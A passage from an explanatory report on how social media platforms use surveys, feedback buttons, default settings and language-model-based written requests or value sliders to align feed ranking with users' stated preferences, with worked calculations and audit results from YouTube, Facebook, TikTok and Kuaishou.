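Even if a platform chooses whom to ask at random, the people who answer will not be a random sample. Suppose it asks 1,000 viewers, half of them heavy users of the app and half light users, whether a video was worth their time.

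| | Asked | Answered | Said yes | Share of answers that were yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 500 | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Light users | 500 | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Total | 1,000 | 60 | 44 | 73% |

If those who answered are typical of their groups, then 80 per cent of heavy users and 40 per cent of light users liked the video, or 60 per cent overall. The raw result of 73 per cent is too high because heavy users were five times as likely to answer.

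Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by dividing each answer by the probability of getting it. Heavy users answered with probability 0.10, so each of their answers counts 1/0.10 = 10 times. Each light user's answer counts 1/0.02 = 50 times. The weighted share of yes answers is then

(40 × 10 + 4 × 50) / (50 × 10 + 10 × 50) = 600/1,000 = 60%

The correction makes the estimate less precise, because ten light users now carry half the total weight. If one of them had answered differently, the result would have moved by five percentage points. The 60 weighted answers are about as informative as 33 answers of equal weight. Engineers therefore often limit how much any one answer can count. Zhang and colleagues do this by setting a minimum for the probability. With a minimum of 0.05 in this example, a light user's answer would count 20 times and the estimate would be 69 per cent. That estimate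 is steadier, but it brings back much of the original error.

Platforms don't know each person's probability of answering, so they train a second model to estimate it. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes such a model at TikTok. One of its most important inputs is how many surveys the person has submitted before. Bakhshi and colleagues estimate the probability from age, region, time on the platform and activity, then check that the weighted respondents resemble the whole sample on each of these.

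Weighting can only balance characteristics that the platform has measured. If the light users who answered were the few who felt strongly about the video, counting them fifty times would attribute their opinion to hundreds of people who had none. People who never answer are a worse problem, since they have no answers to weight. Zhang and colleagues built their company dataset from 9,756 people who all had survey interactions, and trained their satisfaction model only on users who had given both positive and negative answers. They tested the correction by how well the system predicted clicks. The video that a user went on to click ranked first among 100 in 36.4 per cent of cases with the correction and 35.2 per cent without it. This small gain doesn't show that the system became better at estimating the satisfaction of people who ignore surveys.

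### Predicting the missing answers

The next step is to train a model on the corrected answers and use it to predict how each user would answer about each candidate post. The main difficulty is that billions of clicks can outweigh a few thousand answers.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes adding a small model to the ranking system for Reels, Facebook's short-video feed. The main ranking model already predicts whether a user will like, share or finish a video. The small model takes these predictions as inputs, along with some new features of the user and the video, and learns which combinations go with a good answer to the question about interests. It might learn, for example, that a long viewing time means less when a like or a follow is unlikely. It doesn't need many survey answers because it builds on the main model's predictions.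 The drawback is that its inputs are mostly predictions of engagement. If two videos have similar predictions and the added features don't separate them, the small model can't use the survey answers to tell them apart.

Zhang and colleagues first train a separate satisfaction model to estimate the missing survey answers. The main recommender then learns from these estimates as though users had given them. Li and colleagues instead train the main ranking model directly on the survey answers. They reserve a small set of the model's parameters for learning from surveys, so that updates from clicks don't overwrite what it learned. They also train the model on pairs of videos to score the one with the better survey answer higher. This method comes from chatbot training, where people choose which of two replies they prefer.

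All these predictions are rough. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically correlated at around 0.2 with users' actual answers. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance explained, so the predictions explain only about 4 per cent of the variance in the answers. That makes them nearly useless for telling what a particular user thinks of a particular post.

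A ranking, however, has to do well only on average over many posts. Suppose that predictions and answers both follow a normal distribution, and that the platform shows only the 10 per cent of posts with the highest predictions. The average prediction in that top tenth is about 1.75 SD above the mean. Real answers rise by the correlation times that amount:

0.2 × 1.75 ≈ 0.35 SD

If half of all posts would get a yes, about 64 per cent of the chosen posts would. The platform would still often be wrong about individual posts, but users would see a noticeably better selection. Choosing only the top 2 per cent would raise the average answer by about 0.48 standard deviations.

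This calculation rests on two assumptions that somewhat favour the platform. The first is that the survey prediction alone decides what people see, whereas in a real feed it is one of many terms. The second is that the correlation holds among the posts that could be shown to the same person. Some people say yes to nearly everything, and a model can achieve a respectable correlation across all users just by recognising them, but that doesn't help it decide which of two posts to show one of those people. Workshop participants also said that the same model could perform differently on different content, such as cats and politics. The gap between engagement and stated preference seems to be largest in politics, so a platform should check the correlation there separately.

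Meta's predictions appear to be better than 0.2. When the company's earlier rules classified a Reels video as matching a user's interests, the user agreed 48.3 per cent of the time, compared with 63.2 per cent for the new model. The share of matching videos that Meta identified rose from 45.4 to 66.1 per cent, and overall accuracy rose from 59.5 to 71.5 per cent.

These figures imply that about 39 per cent of the surveyed videos counted as a match. If so, always predicting "no match" would have been right about 61 per cent of the time, slightly more often than Meta's earlier rules. The 12-point gain in accuracy is therefore due as much to how poor the old rules were as to the new model. The figures also imply a correlation of about 0.41 between the new model's classifications and users' answers, compared with 0.14 for the old rules. A correlation of 0.41 is still good by the standard of the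 workshop, though the real figure may be lower if the engineers left out lukewarm answers when they converted the five-point scale to yes or no.

### Giving the prediction a weight

Once every candidate has a predicted answer, engineers can add it to the ranking score. In the earlier example, post A scored 0.55 for its predicted clicks and comments, and post B scored 0.30. Suppose the model gives A a 40 per cent chance of a "worth your time" answer and B a 70 per cent chance. With a weight of w on this prediction, the scores become:

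A = 0.55 + 0.40w

B = 0.30 + 0.70w

B overtakes A when 0.30w is more than 0.25, so the weight w must be above about 0.83. At a weight of 0.5, A still leads 0.75 to 0.65, but at a weight of 1, B leads 1.00 to 0.95.

The weight needed depends on how far apart the predictions are, and a weak model's predictions stay close to the average. If half of all answers are yes, and a well-calibrated model's predictions correlate at 0.2 with the answers, the predictions have a standard deviation of about 0.1. Most would lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so a gap as wide as the one between A and B would be rare. If two posts were 0.1 apart in predicted answers, the weight would have to exceed 2.5 to offset the same difference in engagement. A company can therefore truthfully say that its ranking includes survey predictions even if their weight is too small to change the order much.

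TikTok's formula has the same additive form, with a separate weight for each possible answer. In its surveys, TikTok asks users whether they liked a video and whether it is suitable for the platform, with follow-up reasons such as "hateful", "violent" or "sexually suggestive". The model predicts the chance of each complaint, so engineers can, for example, penalise a video more heavily if the user would probably find it disgusting than if they would find it dull.

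Bakhshi and colleagues leave most videos' scores unchanged. A video gets a fixed bonus if its predicted chance of a positive answer is above 0.76, and a penalty if the chance is below 0.38, which grows as the prediction falls. The team chose the upper threshold so that, leaving out neutral answers, 80 per cent of the videos above it would get a positive answer. For the lower threshold they aimed for 60 per cent negative answers on the same basis, so users would want more of about four in ten of the penalised videos. That error rate is high for a penalty, which is perhaps a reason to keep the penalty small.

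In the system that Li and colleagues describe, the final score has no separate term for the survey. The survey affects the ranking only through training, where engineers decide how much the survey pairs count. An outside auditor with the ranking formula would find no weight on user satisfaction, even though the survey answers had affected every score.

Meta also uses its Reels predictions earlier, to help find candidate videos that fit a user's interests. Ranking can only reorder the candidates already selected. If the first stage selects a few hundred videos for their popularity, a video about restoring old clocks may never be scored.

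Engineers choose the weight by A/B test. They might give four random groups of users weights of 0, 0.5, 1 and 2, and compare the results after two weeks. The choice is difficult because a full ranking formula often has hundreds of terms, and the best weight for one depends on the others. Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms can explore only a small part of the possible combinations, because reliable comparisons need many large, long experiments. Someone must also decide which result counts, because if staff choose the weight that produces the most watch time, survey answers become another way to increase watch time.

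### Results on live platforms

In 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to its "worth your time" survey question to its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent during a 15-day test. That is a large effect for a change that didn't involve judging what is true. The result comes from an internal document, though, and shows an improvement in something the company already measured, not that users were happier with their feeds.

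The table gives the main published results of the newer systems. All the figures are comparisons with users who had the existing ranking.

| Source | Test | Change in survey answers | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues (TikTok) | After launch | "Inappropriate" −2.06% | Reports −1.75%, dislikes −2.57% |
| Zhang and colleagues (Kuaishou) | 7 days, 10% of traffic | None given | Watch time per user +0.124%, ratio of positive to negative feedback +0.333% |
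| Li and colleagues (Kuaishou), two settings | 7 days, 5.1% of traffic | "Satisfied" +0.93% and +0.53%, "dissatisfied" −0.65% and −1.13% | Watch time +0.56% and +0.46% |
| Meta (Facebook Reels) | Over 10 million users | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.84% | Engagement +5.2%, rule violations −0.34% |
| Bakhshi and colleagues (Meta) | 14 days | None given | "Not interested" −2.6%, reported content −1.36%, likes +0.17% |

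(Bakhshi and colleagues call their figures percentage points, but one of them is a change in sessions per user, so they are more likely to be ordinary percentage changes.)

The Reels results are the most encouraging, because people in the test gave better answers and the improvement was not tiny. If 39 per cent of answers were high ratings before, a relative increase of 5.4 per cent would bring that to about 41 per cent, or two more well-matched videos in every hundred. TikTok's results are also fairly persuasive, since reports and dislikes fell along with complaints in surveys. People report and dislike videos without being surveyed, so the falls in reports and dislikes don't depend on who chose to answer a survey.

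The SAQRec test is much weaker evidence that users were more satisfied. Zhang and colleagues set out to align recommendations with satisfaction but report no satisfaction answers from the live test. They interpret the increase in watch time as a sign that the system understood people's preferences better. That may be right, but people would also be expected to watch longer if the feed had become harder to stop watching. Li and colleagues do report satisfaction answers, and the gains are real but small. They also describe the increase in watch time as "sustained user value", which seven days of data can't establish.

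The companies chose what to publish, and they were unlikely to publish a conference paper about a survey model that annoyed users or achieved nothing. We can therefore learn little from the evidence about how often such attempts fail. But it is good enough to conclude that adding survey predictions can improve the answers people give, at least for a week or two.

### Pushing a predicted answer too far

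Even if giving predicted survey answers a little weight improves a feed, giving them a lot may not. The model learns to recognise features that usually accompany a good answer rather than whatever makes a post good, and the difference between the two grows once the predictions determine whose posts get an audience.

Imagine that viewers often say yes to short videos in which an expert explains something at a whiteboard. Among the candidates for ranking are 40 excellent videos of this kind, to which 90 per cent of viewers would say yes, and 38 that only look similar, to which half would. The model can't distinguish the two groups, so it predicts 71 per cent for all 78 videos, which is correct on average. The platform then ranks all of them higher, and creators who want an audience start making whiteboard videos. If the number of imitations doubles to 76, the real share of yes answers falls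 to 64 per cent, but the prediction stays at 71 per cent until engineers retrain the model on new answers. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people treat it as a target.

Better predictions wouldn't remove the problem completely, because users' answers are biased. In an audit of Twitter, researchers ranked tweets purely by what users said they wanted, and posts from the other political side largely disappeared. Ranking by perfect predictions of those answers would have had the same effect.

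Platforms have some protection against this. Meta describes the boost for high-interest Reels as modest, and Bakhshi and colleagues use thresholds so that uncertain predictions have no effect. Li and colleagues continuously feed new answers into their model, so imitations should lose their advantage sooner. A random survey is most useful if it continues after launch, because only new answers can show that the predictions no longer match what people think.

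It would also help to judge the new ranking by a question that wasn't used to train it. If engineers train a model on one question and then report better answers to the same question, they may only have found videos that suit its wording. Meta has already put "worth your time" and the question about interests to tens of thousands of people each, so it could rank by one and check the result with the other with little extra effort.

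## Do feedback buttons and feed settings work?

Someone who answers a survey may expect nothing to follow, but anyone who presses a "not interested" button expects the feed to change. Whether such a control works depends on whether pressing it changes what the user sees and whether people press it. Heavy use doesn't show that a button has any effect, and even an effective button helps few people directly if few have found it.

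### What a press can set off

When a user presses a feedback button to reject a post, the simplest response is to remove that post, but the next one may be nearly identical. Blocking the source removes more. After a user presses "don't recommend channel", YouTube should stop suggesting anything from that channel, but many other channels may cover the same subject.

To show less of a subject, the recommender has to infer what the user objected to. Someone who presses "not interested" on a clip of a goalkeeper breaking his leg might be tired of football, dislike seeing injuries, or have already seen the clip. The system can rank similar posts lower, but one press may count for little against months of watching football. If the user keeps watching football, it will probably reappear. Deleting a video from the watch history removes evidence that the user likes the subject without adding evidence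 that they dislike it.

A platform can also train a model on all its users' button presses to predict how likely each person is to reject each post. The prediction then goes into the ranking score with a negative weight, as X's prediction of blocking does. A single press hardly changes that user's own feed, but the combined presses change everyone's feed, including the feeds of people who have never used the button.

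### Two audits of YouTube

In 2022 two groups tested YouTube's buttons and got results that seem to contradict each other. *Does this button work?* reports an experiment by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. Volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's recommendations and randomly assigned what each person's button did. For some it did nothing. For others it sent YouTube a dislike, a "not interested", a "don't recommend channel" or an instruction to remove the video from the watch history. A further group got no button. Between December 2021 and June 2022, 6,147 of the 22,722 participants rejected at least one video, for a total of 30,314 rejected videos.

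A later recommendation counted as bad if it resembled a video that the participant had rejected. According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, research assistants judged the similarity of 44,434 pairs of videos, and a language model estimated it for the other pairs, some 163 million in total. Among the high-risk pairs that the assistants judged, 39 per cent were bad when the button did nothing and 35 per cent when it sent "not interested" (Tubefilter, 2022), so sending that feedback prevented only about one bad recommendation in ten.

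*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) used automated accounts instead of volunteers. In August 2022, 139 accounts ran successfully. Each watched 40 videos on one topic (the alt-right, antitheism, the political left or the political right) and then tried 40 times to get rid of that topic, using the same method each time. The researchers recorded the top ten home page recommendations and the top ten beside one particular video at the start, after the watching and at the end.

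Watching videos on a topic raised its share of the home page from 2–11 per cent to 20–37 per cent. Pressing "not interested" then removed most of it. Antitheist videos, for example, fell from 42 to 2 per cent of recommendations.

| Button | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in the topic's share of the home page (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
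| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike a recommended video | 12% | 30% |

Much of the disagreement may be due to how often each topic was rejected. Mozilla's participants who rejected anything rejected about five videos each, on whatever subjects annoyed them, while the automated accounts rejected a single topic up to 40 times. If each press removed 5 per cent of what was left of a topic, two presses would remove about 10 per cent, which is near Mozilla's figure, and 40 would remove 87 per cent, which is near the figure for the automated accounts. The same button could plausibly produce both results, although the 5 per cent is invented and the accounts probably pressed fewer than 40 times, because they could press only when a video on the topic was on the home page.

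The automated accounts also watched no videos while they were pressing the buttons. Mozilla's volunteers kept using YouTube and, as Liu and colleagues note, may have watched videos similar to the ones they had rejected. Mozilla concedes that this could justify some of the recommendations it counted as bad, and that a single press perhaps shouldn't remove a subject permanently. Mozilla also recorded recommendations in the sidebar next to videos as well as on the home page. In the audit with automated accounts, no method had a significant effect in the sidebar, so including it would lower the average effect.

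"Don't recommend channel" came first in Mozilla's study but well behind in the other audit. One possible reason is that, with only a few presses, blocking one channel completely may remove more unwanted videos than slightly reducing recommendations on a whole subject. After one of Mozilla's participants removed from their watch history a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough for lunch, YouTube recommended dozens more with the same title pattern over the next three months. If they all came from one channel, a block would have stopped them. In the other audit, each topic spanned many channels, and nearly all the videos that remained after the blocks came from channels the account had not yet blocked.

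Mozilla's figures are probably the better guide for someone who presses a button occasionally. The other audit shows what a determined person could have achieved on the home page, but its estimates of the differences between buttons are rough because it used five accounts for each combination of topic and method.

### When persistence does not help

A case from Facebook shows that persistence isn't always enough. *Martwisz się o zdrowie?* ("Worried about your health?", 2023), by the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon Foundation, describes a user the group calls Joanna, who has an anxiety disorder centred on her health. Panoptykon and Piotr Sapieżyński of Northeastern University followed her feed for almost two months in the summer of 2023. Facebook labelled more than 2,500 posts as suggested for her, and 1,416 of them dealt with subjects she had named as distressing, such as young people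 dropping dead or an itch that turns out to be cancer.

For a week, Joanna pressed "I don't want to see this" on every post about death or illness. Tech and Social Cohesion reports that she did this over 100 times, which is consistent with the average of 27 such posts a day. She then stopped and waited, but her feed didn't improve. Sapieżyński's explanation is that her activity still resembled that of people who engage with such posts, and that Facebook's algorithm treats engagement as a wish for more. Panoptykon adds that pressing the button is also engagement. Nobody outside Facebook can check whether the company counted her button presses that way.

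This case involves only one person, and there is no comparison to show what her feed would have looked like if she hadn't pressed the button. She could have missed a modest reduction. But a control that is useful to someone in her position should produce a change she can notice after a week of constant pressing. An earlier Panoptykon case, published by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, had a similar outcome with advertising. Changes to a user's ad settings did not appear to reduce the most troubling ads, which were about the health of babies before and after birth.

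A YouTube spokesperson told MIT Technology Review (2022) that the site's feedback buttons do not filter out whole topics or viewpoints because this could create echo chambers. That worry is reasonable for politics, since a simulated feed built from Twitter users' stated preferences lost most posts from the other side. But it is a poor reason to keep showing sudden deaths to a woman with health anxiety, and a platform could treat the two kinds of request differently.

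All these tests are now dated. TikTok has since introduced a slider for seeing more or less of a subject and a way to reset the feed, Instagram lets people add and remove topics for its short videos, and Bluesky users can switch to a different ranking algorithm. Some platforms are also trying out written requests, which the next section covers. We can't tell from the 2022 and 2023 figures whether any of these controls work, or even whether the old buttons still behave as they did, since a company can change what a button does without changing its label.

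### Who uses the controls

At the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues organised, most of the platforms said that only a few per cent of their users actively use controls other than following accounts. Research on Twitter in 2022 found that between 1 and 10 per cent of users had opted out of the algorithmic feed.

Many people don't know these controls exist. Liu and colleagues surveyed American adults who use YouTube and estimated that 44 per cent were unaware of the "not interested" button and only 35 per cent knew about "don't recommend channel". Among those who knew of "not interested" and had received unwanted recommendations, 83 per cent had used it to get rid of them. The platforms' figures of a few per cent are much lower, but they describe active use, while the survey asked whether people had ever used the button.

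The design of the controls is partly to blame. Superbloom's *Dark patterns in user controls*, a usability review of YouTube, says that many of YouTube's apparent controls are really dark patterns, designs that steer people towards what suits the company. According to Liu and colleagues' summary of the review, some features were hard to reach, and users often got only a vague message about what pressing a button had done. People who can't tell whether a button worked have little reason to press it again.

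People use controls much more when they are easier to find. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that it had increased participation as much as tenfold, and the techniques they describe include putting the control on each item. In Mozilla's experiment, people who saw an added button on recommendations were more than twice as likely to reject a video as those who had to use YouTube's own menus. But if the extension divided participants evenly, about two thirds of those with the button never pressed it, even though they had joined the study to test it.

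Controls look more successful in small groups of enthusiasts. In *Beyond Centralization*, Slokom and Bellogin (2026) gave 22 volunteers a film recommender whose controls included a switch between personalised and more varied suggestions. Over 53 days, the volunteers changed their settings 248 times, or about 11 times each, and told the system at least 79 times not to recommend a film again. People will evidently use controls when they are interested and the effect is immediate, but volunteers in a study of user control are not much like people casually scrolling through a feed.

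People who rarely use feedback buttons may still try to shape their feeds in other ways. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. These users pressed "not interested" mainly to get rid of inappropriate posts or make the feed more relevant. When they wanted more variety, they were more likely to search for something new or skip quickly past videos, even ones they would normally enjoy. They meant these skips as a signal to the platform, but the log records them in the same way as skips out of boredom. The platform may then treat a user who wanted a change from cat videos as someone who no longer likes them.

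### Defaults and silence

The fact that few people change a setting doesn't show that the rest are happy with it, as Meta's own figures illustrate. *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023) describes an initiative at Facebook and Instagram to hide a post's like count from everyone but its creator, partly to relieve teenagers' stress about likes. According to an internal document from 2021 that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 0.72 per cent of people hid like counts when they had to choose to do so, but 35 per cent left them hidden when hiding was the default.

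The second figure means that the other 65 per cent switched the counts back on. If the two groups of users were comparable, then about 65 per cent wanted visible counts enough to change the setting, fewer than 1 per cent wanted hidden counts enough to do so, and the remaining 34 per cent or so kept whichever default they were given. Under the ordinary default of visible counts, all but 0.72 per cent leave the setting alone, so their inaction doesn't distinguish people who would insist on seeing the counts from people who would also have accepted hidden ones.

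The same caution applies to a reformer who hides the counts and points to the 35 per cent as satisfied users. Leaving a default unchanged is weak evidence of preferring it, whichever default it is. The evidence is weaker still if people don't know the setting exists or find it hard to change. Meta's surveys of young users found that some thought it "overwhelming" to try to change their notification settings. A company that wants to know which default people prefer could show a random sample both versions and make them pick one.

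Nearly two thirds of users overrode a default they disliked, so the figures don't show that people are helpless. These users could see at once that something was missing from their posts, but people have much less to react to when a ranking algorithm leaves out posts they never see.

### What rare presses can teach a model

A feedback button that people rarely press can still be very informative when they do press it, but the platform learns almost nothing when they don't. Suppose a platform shows 100,000 posts, of which 10,000 are unwelcome to the person who sees them. Users press the X in the corner on 2 per cent of the unwelcome posts (200) and 0.05 per cent of the others (45). Of the 245 posts with a press, 82 per cent are unwelcome. Of the posts without one, 9.8 per cent are unwelcome, barely below the 10 per cent for all posts.

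Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions only about 0.5 per cent as often as positive ones. On a platform with a billion positive reactions a day, that would still be five million negative ones, which is plenty to train a model. The company used light negative feedback, such as a click on the X, to predict how likely a user was to dislike a post, and added the prediction to its ranking. Cunningham and colleagues report from the internal documents that, compared with the existing feed, "worth your time" answers rose by 3.3 per cent, answers that a post helped people to understand political issues rose by 3.9 per cent, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10 per cent.

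These results are more persuasive than a fall in dislikes, because the surveys measured something the model had not learned to predict. People who never press the X could also benefit. It is harder to measure a control's effect on the few people who choose to use it, and a later section explains how to test that.

### Selection bias and organised pressing

A model trained on presses of a dislike button learns the dislikes of the people who press it. Suppose 1,000 people see each of two posts. A post about a local election irritates 100 people who often use the button, and 20 per cent of them press it. A giveaway scam irritates 300 people who rarely use the button, and 2 per cent of them press it. The election post gets 20 presses and the scam gets 6, so a simple count would push the election post down much further, although the scam irritates three times as many people.

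Platforms could give more weight to presses from people who rarely press, much as they do with survey answers. But a survey distinguishes someone who says a post was fine from someone who doesn't reply. With a button, both do nothing, so the platform can't as easily tell whose opinions are missing. A random survey on the same posts would help to show how much people who press the button differ from everyone else.

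Some people also press feedback buttons to change what others see. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 study of Twitter users who reported or dismissed posts to benefit themselves or a cause. Rare signals are especially easy to distort this way. If 100,000 people see a post and 0.1 per cent reject it, it gets 100 rejections, and an organised group of 400 can raise that to 500. If 5 per cent like the post, the same group could add only 8 per cent to its 5,000 likes.

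Platforms respond by capping or normalising these signals. A cap might limit how far presses can lower a post in total, so that any further presses make no difference. Normalising could mean comparing a person's presses with their usual rate, so that a press from somebody who rejects everything counts for less.

Some have also explored trust scores for individual users, which might depend on how often moderators upheld a person's earlier reports. If the 400 organised users in the example had a score of 0.1 and the 100 ordinary ones 0.8, the weighted total would be 40 + 80 = 120. The campaign would then raise the total by half instead of multiplying it by five. Platforms can use such scores to decide whether to rank a post lower at once or send it to a human reviewer, and to identify the people behind a campaign.

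These defences can suppress sincere complaints, because a group of people who share an objection can look just like a campaign. If a hundred members of a small religious community reject a post that mocks them, a cap may mute their complaint. If moderators reject a user's valid reports, trust scores will also give less weight to that user's later ones. A partial remedy is to consider who presses the button as well as how many people do. Facebook found that negative reactions from a diverse set of people, added up for each account that posts, were good at identifying low-quality content. This makes it harder for a campaign by like-minded users to succeed, but it doesn't help the small religious community.

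Much of this difficulty arises only when one person's press affects other people's feeds. If a press changed only the presser's own feed, a campaign would be pointless, but the majority who never press would lose the benefit of the dislike model. A platform can get most of the protection from campaigns and most of the model's benefit by counting a press heavily for the person who made it and lightly, with caps and trust scores, for everyone else. Joanna's hundred requests would then have been enough to change her own feed, whatever other users thought of the same posts.

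## Can users steer a feed in plain language?

Someone who presses "not interested" on a clip of a goalkeeper breaking his leg could be objecting to the football or to the injury. In writing, she could specify which: "Keep the football, but no injuries." Large language models can check whether a clip fits that request. Doing this fast enough for a platform with millions of users and billions of posts is harder, and finding out whether people are happier with the result is harder still.

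### How a request becomes a score

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, describe a method that builds on the ranking score most large platforms already use. They keep the usual weighted sum of predictions and add one term:

score = usual score + w × fit

The fit is the user's predicted satisfaction with an item, given what they asked for. The weight w sets how much the request counts relative to predicted clicks and comments. The platform can choose w, or let the user choose it.

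Asking a language model how well every item fits each request would take 10 billion calls if a platform had 10 million videos and 1,000 people wrote requests at the same moment. Carroll and colleagues avoid this by training two embedding models to imitate the language model's judgments. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents what a text means. One model produces an embedding for the request, taking account of the user, and the other produces one for each item. The predicted fit is the dot product of the two embeddings, calculated by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results.

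Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the request is (0.8, 0.6), post B from the earlier example is (0.7, 0.5) and post A is (0.3, −0.2), then

fit of B = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.86

fit of A = 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.6 × (−0.2) = 0.12

Post A led by 0.55 to 0.30 before the request, so B overtakes it once w is above about 0.34.

The platform can compute the items' lists in advance. When a request arrives, the platform needs to compute one new embedding, for the request itself, and do a great many multiplications, each of which takes very little computing power. Carroll and colleagues estimate that with 10 million items and 1,000 simultaneous requests, their method would be at least 100 million times more efficient than asking the language model about every item.

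They built a working version for films using MovieLens, a public collection of about 32 million ratings of some 87,000 films. Language models produced all 220,000 training examples. One model summarised the films, another invented requests of ten kinds (from "need something short" to lifelong rules and hopes of developing better taste), and a third rated how well films matched the requests.

The system had no human judgments of whether a film suited a request. That hardly matters for "Movies with a green ogre", which returned *Shrek 2* and *Shrek*. But it would be a problem for "respectful posts about immigration", because people disagree about what is respectful. The ranking would follow what the language model classifies as respectful unless the platform corrected it with users' own answers.

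The weight on the request was also very high in the user study. Carroll and colleagues found that adding the raw scores worked poorly, so they ranked the films by predicted engagement and by fit to the request, then combined the two positions with a weight of 0.995 on the request. If the two weights add up to one, as they normally do in an interpolation, one place in the request ranking counted as much as 199 places in the engagement ranking. With 87,000 films, the full length of the engagement ranking counted as much as only about 440 places in the request ranking, so past taste could do little more than reorder the films that best fitted the request.

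Relying heavily on a user's written request is fine for choosing tonight's film, where the system works much like a personalised search. A feed that someone scrolls through for months would need to give the request less weight, because nobody writes down everything they like. A user who asks for more local news presumably still wants to see her sister's holiday photos.

### Why the request has to reach the first stage

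A request that only reorders the short list of candidates can't add anything the first stage left out. Suppose that 1,000 of a platform's 10 million videos are about restoring old clocks, and the first stage picks 500 candidates without looking at the request. If clock videos are no more likely to be picked than others, the expected number among the candidates is 500 × 1,000/10,000,000 = 0.05. About 19 times out of 20, there will be no clock videos to move up.

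CTRL-Rec's dot products take so little compute that a platform can also use them in the first stage, to search all its items for ones that fit the user's request. Most other experiments with language models and feeds haven't done this. For example, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Alexandria*, reorder about 70 posts at a time, all of which X's own algorithm has already selected.

Reordering is better suited to requests to see less of something, since the unwanted posts are already on the list and the software only has to move them down. It still fails if there is little else on the list. More than half of the posts that Facebook suggested to Joanna, the user with health anxiety, dealt with subjects she had named as distressing. Reordering could have put the other posts first, but she would have reached the distressing ones by scrolling further.

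### Tests on films

Carroll and colleagues first tested how far requests could move a set of recommendations. They picked pairs of MovieLens users at random and tried to make the first user's top ten films more like the second's. They started with the best combination of genre and decade filters they could find. Then a language model acting as the user compared the current films with the target, wrote a request, checked the result and tried again, up to three times. The requests closed roughly 30 to 45 per cent of the remaining distance to the target. The gains were larger for pairs whose tastes were further apart.

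This result is closer to an upper limit than to what people would achieve. The simulated user could see the feed it was trying to reach, whereas a real user has at best a vague idea of it. The researchers also kept the best of several attempts, chosen using the same distance measure they report.

They then recruited 19 users of Letterboxd, a site where people log and rate films. Each participant spent eight minutes looking for films with genre and decade filters alone, and eight minutes with the same filters plus written requests. Four of the measures in the table are ratings on a seven-point scale, where 7 means "strongly agree", and two are shares of the recommended films.

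| Measure | Filters only | Filters and requests | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to control recommendations | 4.4 | 5.4 | Yes |
| Could express preferences | 3.2 | 6.2 | Yes |
| Satisfied with recommendations | 4.9 | 5.7 | Yes |
| Took a lot of effort | 3.4 | 3.6 | No |
| Films marked "interested" | 14% | 16% | No |
| Films already seen | 15% | 5% | Yes |

The large gain in expressing preferences is unsurprising, since people were comparing a text box with two menus. The gain in satisfaction is more interesting but less secure, with a p-value of 0.046 before correction for multiple tests. Participants could tell which version was new, and some were personal contacts of the researchers, so politeness may explain part of the gain in satisfaction. Carroll and colleagues say that the requests did not reduce engagement, but a test with 19 people and eight minutes of use is too small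 to rule out a fair-sized drop.

The study didn't measure participants' wellbeing or record whether they later watched the films and were glad they had. Films are also an easy case, because people expect to spend some time choosing one and the language models' training data probably covered most of them. A social feed has to recommend posts written ten minutes ago to readers who opened the app with nothing particular in mind.

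### Sliders for values

A platform can give users a list of values with a slider for each, instead of a blank box. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) uses 19 values from Schwartz's theory of basic human values, a standard scheme in cultural psychology. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on each value, and each slider runs from −1 to 1. If a user sets "caring" to 1 and "power" to −0.5, a post with 4 for caring and 2 for power gets 1 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 3. Kolluri and colleagues do much the same with 78 values from six frameworks, including "cheerful", "wisdom" and "restraint".

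A list can remind people of preferences they would never have thought to write down. One of Kolluri's participants came across "obedient", thought of videos by "trad wives", and realised they didn't want to see them. Of 12 people who tried both a single framework and the full library, 10 preferred the library. In a larger experiment, participants given all 78 values adjusted almost half on average, though they had only ten minutes and were being paid.

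Whether people notice the result is less certain. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues showed participants two versions of their own X feed side by side, one in X's order and one ranked by values, and asked which was which. When the researchers ranked the feed by a single value that the person held strongly, 76 per cent of answers were right. When 250 other participants set the sliders themselves, 63 per cent were right. This figure was 73 per cent for those who moved one slider and 62 per cent for those who moved several.

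Guessing would give 50 per cent. If people either recognised their feed or guessed, a score of roughly 63 per cent means they recognised it only about 27 per cent of the time (27 plus half of the remaining 73). Yet the feeds had changed so much that, among participants who could move all 19 sliders, the correlation between the new order and X's was only 0.06. A control can therefore reorder a feed almost completely while users struggle to see that it changed in the way they asked. People who can't see that are unlikely to keep adjusting their feed.

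Users can't express conditions with sliders either. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues give the example of someone who wants posts to express caring and concern for society's safety, but only when the posts are political. A user could say this in one sentence, so they suggest natural language as a next step.

### Feeds that people build themselves

Bluesky, a social network with an open technical standard, lets outsiders build feeds that its users can add to the app. Skyfeed and Graze help people build these feeds with rules about keywords, accounts and interactions. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) replaces the rules with the user's written description of what the feed is for. A language model uses the description to propose accounts and other sources, subjects to include and subjects to limit, all of which the user can edit. The model then gives every post from those sources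 a score from 0 to 10, and the user decides how much relevance, recency and popularity should count.

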